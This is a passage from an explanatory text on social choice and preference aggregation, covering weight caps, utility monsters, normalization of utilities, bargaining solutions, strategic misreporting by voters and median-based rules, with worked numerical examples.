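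An agent can impose a winner on the group exactly when its weight is above 1/2. Suppose an agent with weight w gives its favourite 1 and every other option 0. The favourite's total is then at least w, and no rival's total can exceed 1 − w, so the favourite is certain to win if w is above 1/2. If w is exactly 1/2, the other agents can still force a tie by all giving the same rival 1 and the favourite 0.

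The condition takes misreporting into account. Suppose an agent with a weight of 0.6 values A at 1 and B at 0.8, while everyone else values B at 1 and A at 0. If all the agents report honestly, B wins by 0.88 to 0.6. If the first agent reports 0 for B, A wins by 0.6 to 0.4. *Group Decision Making with Incomplete Information* calls an agent with this power a "strategic dictator". Such an agent can always get its favourite, but may have to lie about how much it likes the alternatives.

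An agent with still more weight can impose its complete ranking on the group. The same paper gives the example of three agents with weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and five options that the first agent values at 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. Between each option and the next, the first agent contributes a weighted margin of 0.98 × 0.25 = 0.245, while the other two together can contribute at most 0.02 in the other direction. The group's ranking must therefore match the first agent's. When the first agent's utilities are evenly spaced like this, a weight above (m − 1)/m is enough for m options, or 0.8 for five.

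The argument for a cap extends to coalitions, which Dias and Sarabando also consider. Agents with a combined weight above 1/2 can impose a winner if they all give it 1 and everything else 0. With equal weights, any majority can do this, as we saw with coordinated voters under range voting. Whatever the weights, at least one majority of each size can do it, because the k largest of n weights add up to at least k/n, which is more than 1/2 when k is more than half of n.

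*Group Decision Making with Incomplete Information* tests the cap on a choice of location for a three-day workshop. Five doctoral students scored 20 places in Portugal on criteria such as accommodation and transport. The paper then drew 5,000 sets of weights for the students, first without a cap and then with a cap of 0.5:

| Location | Share of draws in which it came first, no cap | Share with the cap |
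|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | 91.94% | 96.40% |
| Coimbra | 7.94% | 3.60% |
| Porto | 0.12% | 0% |

The cap excluded many sets of weights. If we draw weights uniformly from all sets that sum to 1, the chance that one of n agents has more than half is n/2ⁿ⁻¹. This is 75% for three agents, 31% for five and 2% for ten. Nearly a third of the uncapped draws therefore gave one student enough weight to impose a winner. Lisbon still won most of them because the students' evaluations were quite similar. The cap would matter more in a group whose members had very different preferences.

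A cap on weights limits what an agent can guarantee, but one agent can still outweigh everyone else on a particular choice. In the first row of the five-agent table, agent 5 has a weight of 0.2 and still prevails. Vetschera, Sarabando and Dias (2014), in *Levels of incomplete information in group decision models*, note that cardinal information implicitly gives more influence to members who report large differences between options.

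### Dictators in weighted voting

Some organizations give members different numbers of votes. Shareholders, for instance, usually have one vote per share. A proposal passes if the votes in favour reach a quota, and a member is a dictator if it can pass any proposal alone and the others cannot pass one without it. When the quota is more than half the votes, a member is a dictator exactly when its own votes reach the quota.

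Suppose five members have 60, 10, 10, 10 and 10 votes. With a quota of 51, the first member is a dictator, and the others' votes never change the result. With a quota of 67, the first member needs support from at least one other member to pass anything, but it still has a veto because the other four have only 40 votes between them.

An agent with 60% of the weight is a dictator in a simple majority vote, but when the group adds utilities, the agent can lose if its margin is two thirds or less. A vote counts every preference as equally strong. A weighted majority vote between two options is therefore a weighted sum in which every agent who is not indifferent has a margin of 1, so the threshold 1/(1 + d) falls to 1/2.

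Voting can also give a member with few votes much more influence than it would have in a weighted sum. Suppose three agents have 49, 49 and 2 votes, and the quota is 51. Any two can pass a proposal, so the third agent decides whenever the other two disagree. If the group instead adds utilities with weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, the third agent can decide such a disagreement only when the other two agents' margins are almost equal in size. Even if its own margin is 1, theirs must differ in size by less than 0.02/0.49, or about 0.04.

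### The utility monster

The philosopher Robert Nozick described an extreme case of one agent outweighing a group in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A utility monster is a being that gains far more utility from other people's sacrifices than they lose. If morality requires us to maximize total utility, we seem obliged to sacrifice everything to the monster. Maximizing average utility has the same result when the population size is fixed, because dividing all the totals by the same number does not change their order.

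Suppose 1,001 agents have equal weights, and a policy lowers the utility of 1,000 of them by 10 units each and raises that of the last, a utility monster, by 20,000. The policy raises total utility by 10,000, although everyone except the monster is worse off. A cap of 1/2 on weights would not affect the monster, which has less than 0.1% of the weight but two thirds of all the utility at stake. The cap prevents one agent from overriding the rest only when everyone's utilities have the same upper and lower limits, which is one reason a group might rescale utilities before adding them.

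Barta (2021), in *A Bestiary of Utility Monsters*, distinguishes several kinds of monster by how their utility changes as they consume more. To see why this matters, suppose we divide 1,000 units of food between a monster and ten ordinary people. An ordinary person with x units has a utility of ln(1 + x), so another small amount of food adds utility at a rate of

1/(1 + x).

The person gains utility at a rate of 1 per unit of food when they have none, and the rate falls as they eat. If the monster always gains 2 units of utility per unit of food, giving it everything produces the highest total. Barta calls this a universal monster because it benefits more than anyone else in every situation.

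Now suppose the monster gains only 0.1 per unit of food, a tenth of what a hungry person would gain at first. Each ordinary person should receive food until their rate falls to 0.1, which happens at 9 units. The ten people get 90 units in total, and the monster gets the other 910. It receives 91% of the food despite its low rate because it never becomes full. If 50 units were enough to satisfy it, the other ten people could have 95 each.

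Barta thinks some unequal treatment of this kind is acceptable. A tall person may need more food than a short one, and a dying patient more medical care than someone with a minor injury. He regards limitless needs as a more serious problem, partly because nobody can obtain an infinite supply of goods, and argues that we can exclude such cases by properly specifying the theory's scope. But limiting the supply does not prevent the result in the food example, because the monster takes most of the food whenever its appetite is large compared with what is available, even if that appetite is finite.

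A utilitarian can also accept Nozick's conclusion and say that we should make the sacrifice. Barta considers this too demanding to adopt unless every alternative fails. Part of the difficulty is that the argument for maximizing utility has no obvious limit. Someone who agrees that a small loss to many can be worth a large gain to one person needs a reason to reject the same exchange when both the loss and the gain are larger.

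Nozick's answer is to limit what we may do to people, however much others would benefit. In a group decision, the group would exclude some options before adding up utilities. Barta objects that a ban on requiring sacrifices would excuse someone who let a child drown in a shallow pond to keep their clothes dry. The objection is convincing against a rule that never requires any sacrifice, but a narrower limit could forbid the group from taking someone's life or livelihood while still requiring that person to get their clothes wet to save a child.

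The philosopher Daniel Hausman rejects comparing the monster's utility with ours. He argued in 1995 that differences in utility are arbitrary and that cardinal utilities do not make the monster possible. Barta replies that some goods seem comparable, that we can imagine beings whose minds others could read, and that practical decisions often force us to compare people's interests. But if we cannot compare utilities between people, adding them is meaningless even when there is no monster. By Sen's theorem, a group that keeps Arrow's other conditions then has a dictator, so ruling out comparisons does not by itself prevent one agent from deciding everything.

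Derek Parfit doubted that the utility monster example had much force, because he thought we cannot imagine such a being's life. To outweigh everyone else, its life would have to be millions of times as worth living as ours. Parfit compared this gap to the one between a human life at its best and the life of a barely conscious creature. Barta answers that a moral theory should deal with possible beings as well as actual ones, and that people may eventually create artificial beings of this kind.

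Parfit's reply is much weaker for small groups. A utility monster would need an enormous stake to outweigh all of humanity, but one member of a group of five needs only a little more than four times the average stake of the others. In the earlier street closure example, the decision could easily matter that much more to one resident than to four people who occasionally drive through, and few would call that resident a utility monster.

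Replacing the sum with a rule that helps whoever is worst off changes which agents can dominate. Barta notes that Nozick thought John Rawls's principle of most benefiting the least advantaged had a similar weakness. Suppose one person remains the worst off however much they receive, but always gains slightly from receiving more. A rule that considers only the worst-off person would give them everything, even if each unit did far more good for someone else. To dominate under this rule, an agent only needs to remain worse off than everyone else, rather than gain a great deal from each sacrifice as a monster must under a sum.

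## Putting every agent's utilities on a common scale

A group can give everyone's utilities the same upper and lower limits by normalization, which means rescaling each agent's utilities by a common rule before adding them. The best-known method is relative utilitarianism. It sets each agent's worst option to 0 and best option to 1, then picks the option with the highest total. Agent i's rescaled utility for option x is

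vᵢ(x) = [uᵢ(x) − minᵢ] / [maxᵢ − minᵢ],

where minᵢ and maxᵢ are the agent's lowest and highest utilities. An agent who finds all the options equally good gets 0 for each.

Multiplying an agent's utilities by 100 or adding 50 to them doesn't change vᵢ, so the group can calculate the totals from the agents' preferences over lotteries alone. Even a utility monster can add at most 1 to an option's total. But an agent who hardly cares about any of the options can also add up to 1, and so has as much influence as someone whose life depends on the result.

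### Two options and three

In the original two-plan example, agents 1 to 4 preferred A by 1 point and agent 5 preferred B by 10. If we rescale everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 10, agents 1 to 4 each give A 10 and B 0, while agent 5 gives A 0 and B 10. A now wins by 40 to 10. With only two options, every agent who isn't indifferent gives one the maximum and the other the minimum, so relative utilitarianism is the same as majority rule.

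A third option can reverse this result. Suppose the group adds a plan C, which is much worse than A or B for agents 1 to 4 and exactly as bad as A for agent 5. The rescaled utilities might be:

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents 1 to 4, each | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Agent 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 46 | 0 |

B wins even though four of the five agents rank A first and every agent uses the full scale. Relative utilitarianism therefore violates the majority criterion when there are three or more options.

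C affects the result even though every agent prefers B to it. It stretches the range of agents 1 to 4, which shrinks the gap between A and B on their rescaled utilities. Suppose these agents originally put A 1 point above B and B c points above C. Each then has a rescaled margin of 10/(1 + c) for A, and B wins when

4 × 10/(1 + c) < 10, or c > 3.

So B wins if agents 1 to 4 think the step down from B to C is more than three times as large as the step from A to B. In the table it is nine times as large.

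### Reasons for giving everyone the same range

Harsanyi's theorem lets a group choose any weights and change them whenever the agents' preferences change. Börgers and Choo (2017) point out in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* that a group could give very little weight to agents whose preferences it considers to be in bad taste, or extra weight to an agent whose preferences are unusual. An argument for relative utilitarianism has to show that the weights on the 0-to-1 scale should be constant and equal.

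Dhillon (1995), in *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism*, a working paper that led to a 1998 article, proposed three conditions:

- Extended Pareto: if we divide the agents into any two groups and both groups find one lottery at least as good as another, so does the whole. If one of the groups strictly prefers it, the whole does too.
- Anonymity, as in May's theorem.
- A weak form of independence: the agents' views of a redundant option do not affect how the group ranks the others. An option is redundant if some lottery over the other options is exactly as good as it for every agent.

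Extended Pareto makes each agent's weight depend only on that agent's own preferences, and anonymity makes it depend on them in the same way for everyone. The third condition is much weaker than Arrow's independence condition. If every agent finds plan D exactly as good as a coin toss between A and B, D is redundant. Plan C in the table is not redundant, because agents 1 to 4 find it worse than any lottery over A and B. The condition therefore allows C to affect how the group ranks A and B.

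Dhillon presents the result as close to a generalization of May's theorem to more than two options. However, Börgers and Choo found errors in the statement and proof of the main theorem in Dhillon's 1998 article. When Karni and Weymark (2024) published *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, it was still an open question whether the conditions are sufficient.

In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) kept anonymity and the condition on redundant options but replaced extended Pareto with a weak monotonicity condition and a continuity condition. Without continuity, an agent's weight could depend on how many others had the same preferences.

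Börgers and Choo's own version starts from the trade-offs a planner makes between agents. Suppose the planner can raise agent 1's chance of getting its best option instead of its worst by one percentage point, at agent 2's expense. The exchange rate between them is the number of points agent 2 can lose before the planner objects. Under relative utilitarianism, the rate is always 1. Börgers and Choo derive this from the Pareto condition and three others:

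1. Separability: the rate between two agents depends only on those two agents' preferences. With at least three agents, it follows that each agent's weight depends only on its own preferences, so a group cannot give extra weight to unusual ones.
2. Invariance: the rate stays the same if an agent changes its mind about a redundant option. We can turn any preference into any other by changing the utility of one option at a time, while some other option remains the agent's best and another its worst. At each step, we can choose the other agents' preferences so that the option is redundant. The agent's weight therefore stays the same throughout, and a group cannot penalize bad taste.
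3. Anonymity: this makes the constant weights equal.

The proof requires more than six times as many options as agents, and it excludes some combinations of preferences, such as those in which two agents have identical preferences. Börgers and Choo offer the conditions as a possible description of how planners choose, and take no position on whether planners should choose this way.

Segal (2000), in *Let's agree that all dictatorships are equally bad*, gives a more direct ethical argument for a similar rule about dividing resources. The main premise is that always giving everything to one person is as bad as always giving everything to any other. Suppose person 1 would get a utility of 20 from the whole supply, person 2 would get 50, and each gets 0 from nothing. In a weighted sum, the two dictatorships are equally bad when

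20w₁ = 50w₂,

so person 1's weight must be 2.5 times person 2's. In general, each person's weight is one divided by the most utility they could get from the supply, which gives everyone the same maximum.

The premise is plausible when people have similar needs. But if person 2 would die without the supply and person 1 only wants it for comfort, giving everything to person 1 seems worse than giving everything to person 2, and Segal's weights would not reflect that difference.

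Karni and Weymark say explicitly that giving every agent the same utility range is an ethical judgement. They measure strength of preference on a 0-to-1 scale and add an impartiality condition: if two agents have equally strong opposing preferences and nobody else cares, the group must be indifferent. If both preferences have strength d, then w₁d = w₂d, so the weights are equal. They acknowledge that their scale treats people as having equal capacities for well-being even if their capacities differ.

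### Which options set the scale

Brandl and Brandt use two agents to show how relative utilitarianism violates independence of irrelevant alternatives:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 4/3 | 1 | 0 |

A has the highest total. If agent 1's utility for B were 1/2, B would win by 3/2 to 4/3. If we remove C and rescale, A and B tie at 1 each. The group can therefore favour A, favour B or be indifferent, even though agent 1 always prefers A and agent 2 always prefers B.

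This gives whoever draws up the list of options some power over the result. In the five-agent example, agent 5 could get B adopted by proposing C. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) credits Arrow with noticing in 1951 that adding or removing an option that everyone thinks worse than another can change the result. The paper's measure of inefficiency sets the scale using only the Pareto frontier, the options from which no agent can be made better off without making another worse off.

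If we apply this scale to the five agents, C no longer counts, and A wins by 40 to 10. But suppose agent 5 likes C slightly more than B, so that its utilities for A, B and C are 0, 9.9 and 10. C is then on the frontier because it is agent 5's favourite, and B wins by 45.9 to 40. A tiny change in one agent's opinion of C can therefore reverse the choice between A and B.

Letting other options matter is sometimes reasonable. Peitler and Schlag (2023), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, discuss an example by the economist David Pearce. Four children would get 1,001 toys under option x and 1,000 under option y. A fifth child has a fatal illness that only y would cure. If these two options set the scale, x wins by 4 to 1. The scale could also include four outcomes that are possible but not on offer, in each of which a different one of the first four children dies. Those children's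 utilities for 1,000 and 1,001 toys would then be almost equal, and y would win by nearly 5 to 4.

Peitler and Schlag derive two scales by relaxing different parts of Arrow's framework. Both derivations keep anonymity, a Pareto condition and a von Neumann–Morgenstern preference for the group. If the group's ranking may depend on which options are available, but not on the agents' views of unavailable ones, the scale is based on the available options. If the ranking may depend on unavailable options but must not change when available ones become unavailable, the scale is based on all possible options. The proofs require at least 2n + 4 possible options for n agents.

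Rescaling each agent's utilities using only the available options can lead to cycles, because it turns every choice between two options into a majority vote. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) prove that any method of this general kind can produce cycles if it rescales separately for each decision. Rescaling separately also prevents an agent from having more at stake in one decision than in another.

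Setting the scale with all possible options penalizes agents with impractical wishes. Suppose agent 5 wants a plan D that the group could never carry out, and values it ten times as much as B. Its rescaled utilities are then 10 for D, 1 for B and 0 for A and C. Agents 1 to 4 give D 0, so their other utilities stay the same. B's total falls from 46 to 37, and A wins with 40. Agent 5 cares as much about B as before, but wanting D has removed most of its influence over the choice between A and B.

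### Variance normalization and equal say

Giving all agents the same utility for their best option and the same utility for their worst is only one way to treat them alike. Sen suggested setting each agent's worst option to 0 and scaling the agent's utilities to add up to 1. Computer scientists also often make utilities add up to 1, as *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) notes. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli asked why we should not instead equalize the gap between the average option and the best one.

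The choice of method can change the winner. Suppose agents 1 to 4 give A 10, B 7 and C 0, while agent 5 still gives B 10 and the other options 0. The table shows each agent's margin between A and B divided by the quantity that the method makes equal.

| Quantity made equal | Agents 1 to 4, total margin for A | Agent 5, margin for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst | 1.20 | 1.00 | A |
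| Best minus average | 2.77 | 1.50 | A |
| Average minus worst | 2.12 | 3.00 | B |
| Standard deviation | 2.86 | 2.12 | A |

Sen's method is equivalent to the third row when every agent has the same list of options.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues compare these methods by asking whether they give everyone an "equal say". They mainly study a person who is unsure which moral theory is true and weighs each theory by how likely it seems, but they apply the same mathematics to groups. They argue that two agents with exactly opposite utilities should have equal influence. Sen's and Sepielli's methods fail this test. Suppose one agent has utilities of 10, 0 and 0 for three options, and another has 0, 10 and 10. The first agent's average utility is 3.33 above their worst option, and the second's is 6.67 above theirs, so Sen's method would give the first agent twice the weight of the second.

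Range normalization passes that test but ignores the options between an agent's best and worst. Suppose there are 100 options, and one agent gives 50 of them a utility of 10 and the other 50 a utility of 0. A second agent gives one option 10, one option 0, 49 options 5.5 and 49 options 4.5. In most choices on which they disagree, the first agent has a margin of 10 and the second a margin of 1, so it would take more than ten agents like the second to outweigh one like the first.

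Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give a moral example of the same problem. Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer is at her door, and she can save her family by lying. If saving four people is worth about four lives on the utilitarian scale, it makes a difference of only one five-billionth of that scale's range. The difference between lying and not lying spans the other theory's whole range, so under range normalization she should not lie.

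One proposal is variance normalization, which divides each agent's utilities by their standard deviation. In the 100-option example, the standard deviation is 5 for the first agent and about 0.86 for the second. After normalization, the agents' typical margins are 2 and 1.16, so two agents like the second are enough to outweigh one like the first.

One argument for this method is geometric. We can treat an agent's utilities for m options as the coordinates of a point in m-dimensional space. An agent who is indifferent between all the options lies on the line where every coordinate is equal, and has no influence on the result. We can therefore measure an agent's say by its distance from that line, which is

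√[(u(x₁) − ū)² + … + (u(xₘ) − ū)²],

where ū is the agent's average utility. This is the standard deviation multiplied by √m. In the original two-plan example, agent 1's point is (6, 5) and agent 5's is (0, 10), so agent 5 is ten times as far from the line. Variance normalization moves everyone to the same distance.

The argument depends on using straight-line distance. Measuring distance by the largest difference in any one coordinate would support range normalization instead, and adding up the absolute differences across coordinates would support equalizing the average distance from each agent's median option. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer straight-line distance because it treats all directions in the space alike, but they accept that this reason is not conclusive.

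The second argument from Cotton-Barratt and colleagues is based on how much an agent would gain from a little extra weight. If an agent's utilities for two options differ by d, and we know nothing about how the others' utilities will add up, the chance that a small increase in the agent's weight changes the result is roughly proportional to |d|. When the result changes, the agent gains |d|, so its expected gain is roughly proportional to d². The average of d² over all pairs of options is twice the variance, so equal variances give every agent the same expected gain. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think the size of the gain should count as well as the chance of changing the result. If only the chance counted, we should equalize the average of |d| instead.

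Variance normalization reduces to majority rule when there are two options, as range normalization does. It can also overrule a majority when there are three. In the table where agents 1 to 4 gave B a utility of 9, agent 5's margin for B becomes 2.12 and the other four have a combined margin of 0.89 for A, so B beats A.

It can even make one agent dominant on the few choices it cares about most. In the 100-option example, the second agent's margin between its best and worst options is 11.6 standard deviations. That would outweigh five agents like the first, whose margins never exceed 2. Range normalization prevents this because no agent's margin can exceed 1.

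Adding near-duplicate options can also change the winner under variance normalization. Suppose the five agents consider twenty almost identical versions of A and twenty of B, but only one C. Range normalization still puts B ahead by 46 to 40. Under variance normalization, agents 1 to 4 now have a combined margin of 2.59 for A, against agent 5's 2.00 for B, so A wins. The additional versions reduce the standard deviation of agents 1 to 4's utilities because C, the only option they strongly dislike, makes up a much smaller share of the list.

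To deal with this, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues weight each option by the probability, before learning anything about the world, that the decision-maker would face it. A group would have to agree on those probabilities, and they concede that the calculation would be difficult in practice. They also distinguish between claiming that people's utilities have equal variance and adopting equal variance as a fair way to make decisions. A group can adopt it for fairness even if some members have much more at stake.

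### The Nash product and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

Two rules from bargaining theory do not require a common unit. Both start from a fallback point, the utility dᵢ that each agent i would get if the group failed to agree, and consider only options that give every agent at least that much.

The Nash product, which John Nash proposed in 1950, multiplies the agents' gains over the fallback and picks the option with the highest result:

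N(x) = [u₁(x) − d₁] × [u₂(x) − d₂] × … × [uₙ(x) − dₙ].

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, from 1975, divides each agent's gain by the largest gain that agent could get from any eligible option. It then picks the outcome that gives every agent the same fraction, with that fraction as high as possible. This may require a lottery. If the group cannot use lotteries, it can choose the option that maximizes the smallest fraction.

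Rescaling each agent's utilities separately does not change the result of either rule. Multiplying agent 1's utilities by 10 multiplies every option's Nash product by 10, so the order stays the same. For Kalai–Smorodinsky, it multiplies both agent 1's gain and its largest possible gain by 10, so their ratio stays the same. Adding a constant to an agent's utilities raises its fallback by the same amount, so its gains stay the same. These rules do not contradict Sen's theorem, because the fallback is extra information that can affect how the group ranks two other options.

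The result can depend heavily on the fallback, which is what the group gets if it cannot agree. Suppose the fallback is C in the example with plans A, B and C. The Nash product is 10⁴ × 0 = 0 for A, because agent 5 gains nothing, and 9⁴ × 10 = 65,610 for B, so B wins. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is a lottery with a 1/11 chance of A and a 10/11 chance of B, which gives every agent 10/11 of its largest possible gain. If the fallback is A instead, the group keeps A, because B would make agents 1 to 4 worse off. If the fallback is B, the group keeps B, because A would make agent 5 worse off.

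An agent whom an option would leave close to its fallback has something close to a veto over that option. Suppose everyone's fallback is 0 and the group must choose between these plans:

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain for agents 1 to 4, each | 10 | 5 |
| Gain for agent 5 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Sum of gains | 40.1 | 30 |
| Nash product | 1,000 | 6,250 |
| Smallest fraction of largest gain | 0.01 | 0.5 |

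A has the larger sum, but both bargaining rules choose B, which halves the gains of four agents to help one. The Nash product would choose A only if agent 5's gain from it were above 0.625. With 20 other agents instead of four, B would win only if agent 5's gain from A were below about 0.00001. The near-veto therefore weakens in larger groups under the Nash product, although an option that gives any agent a gain of exactly zero still loses to one that gives every agent a positive gain. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, the number of other agents makes no difference in this example.

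Lotteries allow a compromise. The Nash product then gives A about a 61% chance, and Kalai–Smorodinsky gives it about 34%.

With lotteries, each outcome also maximizes some weighted sum of the agents' utilities. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) explains that such weights exist for every outcome on the Pareto frontier. For the Nash product, each agent's weight is one divided by its gain at the chosen outcome. In the lottery above, the expected gain is about 8 for each of agents 1 to 4 and about 4 for agent 5, so agent 5 has twice the weight of each of the others. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* calls the two rules "collective normalisations" because each agent's scale depends on everyone's utilities. Relative utilitarianism instead sets each agent's scale from that agent's utilities alone.

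The two rules respond differently when the list of options changes. Removing a losing option other than the fallback never changes the winner under the Nash product, because every other option's product stays the same. It can change the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution if the option was some agent's favourite. Adding an eligible option that one agent values very highly lowers the fraction that agent gets from every other option, so Kalai–Smorodinsky tends to shift the choice in that agent's favour. Relative utilitarianism would instead reduce that agent's influence over the choice among the other options.

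As Peitler and Schlag point out, a group that follows either bargaining rule cannot have von Neumann–Morgenstern preferences. Suppose two agents have a fallback of 0. One option gives agent 1 a gain of 1 and agent 2 nothing, and another does the reverse. Both options have a Nash product of 0, so a group following the Nash rule finds them equally good. But it prefers a coin toss between them, which gives each agent an expected gain of 1/2 and has a product of 1/4. With von Neumann–Morgenstern preferences, the group would have to find the coin toss as good as either option.

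## Exaggerated reports, caps and medians

A group that adds up its members' utilities usually has to ask members to report them. Members who know how the group will use their answers may have a reason to exaggerate, and the sum then depends on their reports rather than their actual utilities.

### Reports without a limit

In the original two-plan example, agents 1 to 4 each prefer plan A by 1 point and agent 5 prefers plan B by 10, so B wins when honest reports are summed. If the group accepts any number as a report, agent 1 can report 100 for A and 0 for B. A then wins, because the margins for A total 103 and the margin for B is 10.

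Any agent can make any option x win by reporting a utility for x far enough above its reported utilities for all other options. The gap must exceed the largest total margin by which the other agents' reports favour any rival over x. This works however small the agent's true preference for x is.

If nobody else exaggerates, agent i always gets the outcome it prefers, even though the rule treats all agents alike. If two agents who disagree both exaggerate, whichever is losing can always win by reporting a larger number. Agent 5 can answer agent 1's 100 with 1,000, and agent 1 can answer that with 10,000. There is therefore no equilibrium, which would be a pair of reports where neither agent could gain by changing its own.

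### Fixed scales

A fixed scale ends the contest by limiting each agent's influence. In range voting from 0 to 10, no agent can put one option more than 10 points ahead of another. With two options, a voter can do no better than to give 10 to their preferred option and 0 to the other, whatever anyone else does. If everyone in the two-plan example votes this way, A wins by 40 to 10, the same scores as after normalization, and range voting is equivalent to majority rule.

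When only some voters exaggerate, they gain at the expense of the honest ones. Suppose three agents each prefer A by 3 points and two each prefer B by 3 points. If everyone reports honestly, A wins 9 to 6. If the two supporters of B report the full 10 points, B wins 20 to 9.

Normalization also limits each agent's influence, but agents can still misreport how they rate the options between their best and worst. In the earlier example with plan C, agents 1 to 4 gave A 10, B 9 and C 0, and B won 46 to 40. If one of those four lowers its score for B from 9 to 2, A wins 40 to 39.

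Ranked ballots leave less room for exaggeration, but by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem they cannot remove it without a dictator when three or more options can win. Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?*, measure how much a voter can gain by lying. They count how many extra honest copies of a voter's ballot would be enough to guarantee a result at least as good as the voter's best lie. With 13 voters, one of their examples becomes:

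| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D |
| 1 | D, A, B, C |
| 3 | B, C, D, A |
| 3 | C, D, A, B |
| 5 | D, C, B, A |

The Borda count elects D with 27 points to C's 26. If the first voter reports C, A, B, D instead, C wins with 28. Two extra ballots matching the first voter's honest ranking would also have elected C. Under instant-runoff voting, the same false report elects C too, but the first voter would need 12 extra honest ballots to guarantee as good a result regardless of how the group breaks ties.

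In the worst case, a lie under the Borda count is worth m − 2 honest votes with m options, regardless of the number of voters. Under any anonymous rule that satisfies the majority criterion, a lie can be worth at least (n − 1)/2 honest votes with n voters. With five options and 1,001 voters, these figures are 3 and 500. Berker and colleagues also prove that, if every option can win, no anonymous rule has a limit below m − 2 that holds for every number of voters. By this measure, the majority criterion makes a rule more vulnerable to a single dishonest voter in a large election.

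### Averaging preference vectors

A cap can also strengthen a majority when a group averages its members' opinions. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied this in connection with the Moral Machine, a project that asked millions of people what a self-driving car should do in an unavoidable accident. Noothigattu and colleagues had proposed describing each outcome by a list of attributes x and each person's views by a list of weights θ, called a preference vector. The person's score for an outcome is

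θ · x = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θₖxₖ,

where k is the number of attributes. The car would average everyone's preference vectors and choose the outcome with the highest score.

Feffer and colleagues consider a majority and a minority, with identical preferences within each group. Every vector has length 1, so nobody can gain influence by reporting larger numbers, and the pairs of outcomes the car might face vary evenly in all directions. The minority's share of the disputes between the groups is then

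(angle between the average and the majority's vector) / (angle between the two groups' vectors).

If the minority is 30% of the population and everyone is honest, this gives:

| Angle between the groups' vectors | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|
| 60° | 28% |
| 90° | 26% |
| 120° | 21% |
| 150° | 13% |
| 170° | 4% |

The minority always wins less than its proportional share, and it does worst when the groups disagree most. When their vectors point in nearly opposite directions, they mostly cancel out, leaving a remainder that points in the majority's direction.

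The minority does worse when the groups report strategically. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always choose a report that makes the average match its true vector, whatever the minority reports. The majority therefore wins every dispute in any pure-strategy equilibrium, where neither group randomizes.

In equilibrium, a 30% minority pulls the average as far as it can by reporting a vector at right angles to the majority's true one. The majority turns its own report about 25.4° in the other direction. The sideways pulls, 0.3 × 1 and 0.7 × sin 25.4°, cancel, so the average points exactly where the majority wants.

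A pure-strategy equilibrium exists only if the angle between the groups' true vectors is less than

180° − arcsin[α/(1 − α)],

where α is the minority's share. For a 30% minority the limit is about 155°, and for a 45% minority about 125°. Beyond it, the majority's correction gives the minority a reason to pull the average round the other way. The majority then has a reason to reverse its correction, and the reports never settle.

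The term arcsin[α/(1 − α)] is also the largest angle by which a group with share α can turn the average away from the other group's report. If 99 agents in a group of 100 report the same vector, the remaining agent can turn the average by only about 0.6°. The cap on length thus prevents one agent from dominating a united group, but leaves a large minority with no influence in equilibrium.

Under random dictatorship, the minority would win exactly its proportional share of disputes and have no reason to lie. Feffer and colleagues note the objection that momentous decisions should not depend on one randomly chosen person's views.

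### Medians

Another way to limit an agent's influence is to use the median, which is the middle report in numerical order. Suppose five agents must agree on a budget. Four want 40, 50, 50 and 60, and the fifth wants 100. The average is 60, but the fifth agent can raise it to 100 by reporting 300. The median is 50 whatever the fifth agent reports.

If each agent wants the budget as close as possible to its own ideal, choosing the median report is strategyproof for an odd number of agents. An agent whose ideal is above the median can change the result only by reporting a number below the median, which moves the budget further from its ideal. The same argument applies in reverse to an agent whose ideal is below the median.

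This protection weakens when the group must decide several quantities at once. In *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021) study the point with the smallest total distance to everyone's reports. Each voter in effect pulls the result towards their report with the same force, however far away it is, so a minority cannot drag it wherever they like, even if they collude. But in one case with three voters, one of them can get a result about 13% closer to their ideal by misreporting, and in specially constructed cases the proportional gain has no limit.

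If many voters report independently from a suitably smooth distribution, a strategic voter's gain is very likely to stay below a limit that depends on the distribution. El-Mhamdi and colleagues still see a risk of escalation, because a strategic voter gains by emphasizing the issues on which others are most polarized, and this gives the next voter more reason to do the same.

In the Moral Machine model, taking the median of each quantity separately removes an individual's incentive to lie. But Feffer and colleagues point out that the majority then wins every dispute, even when everyone is honest, because the median report always comes from one of its members.

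### Majority judgment

Medians behave differently when voters score separate options and the option with the highest median wins. Suppose three agents give these scores:

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Agent 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Median | 5 | 9 |

Option b wins 9 to 5, although two of the three agents prefer a. Here the sum also favours b, 23 to 15, because agent 3 cares much more than the others.

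The median can also overrule a majority that cares more than the minority does. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proposed a voting system called majority judgment, in which voters grade each candidate in words, such as "Good" or "Mediocre", and the best median grade wins. Laslier (2018), in *The strange "Majority Judgment"*, gives an example with 101 voters and scores out of 20:

| Voters | A | B |
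|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 11 |
| 50 | 9 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Median | 9 | 10 |

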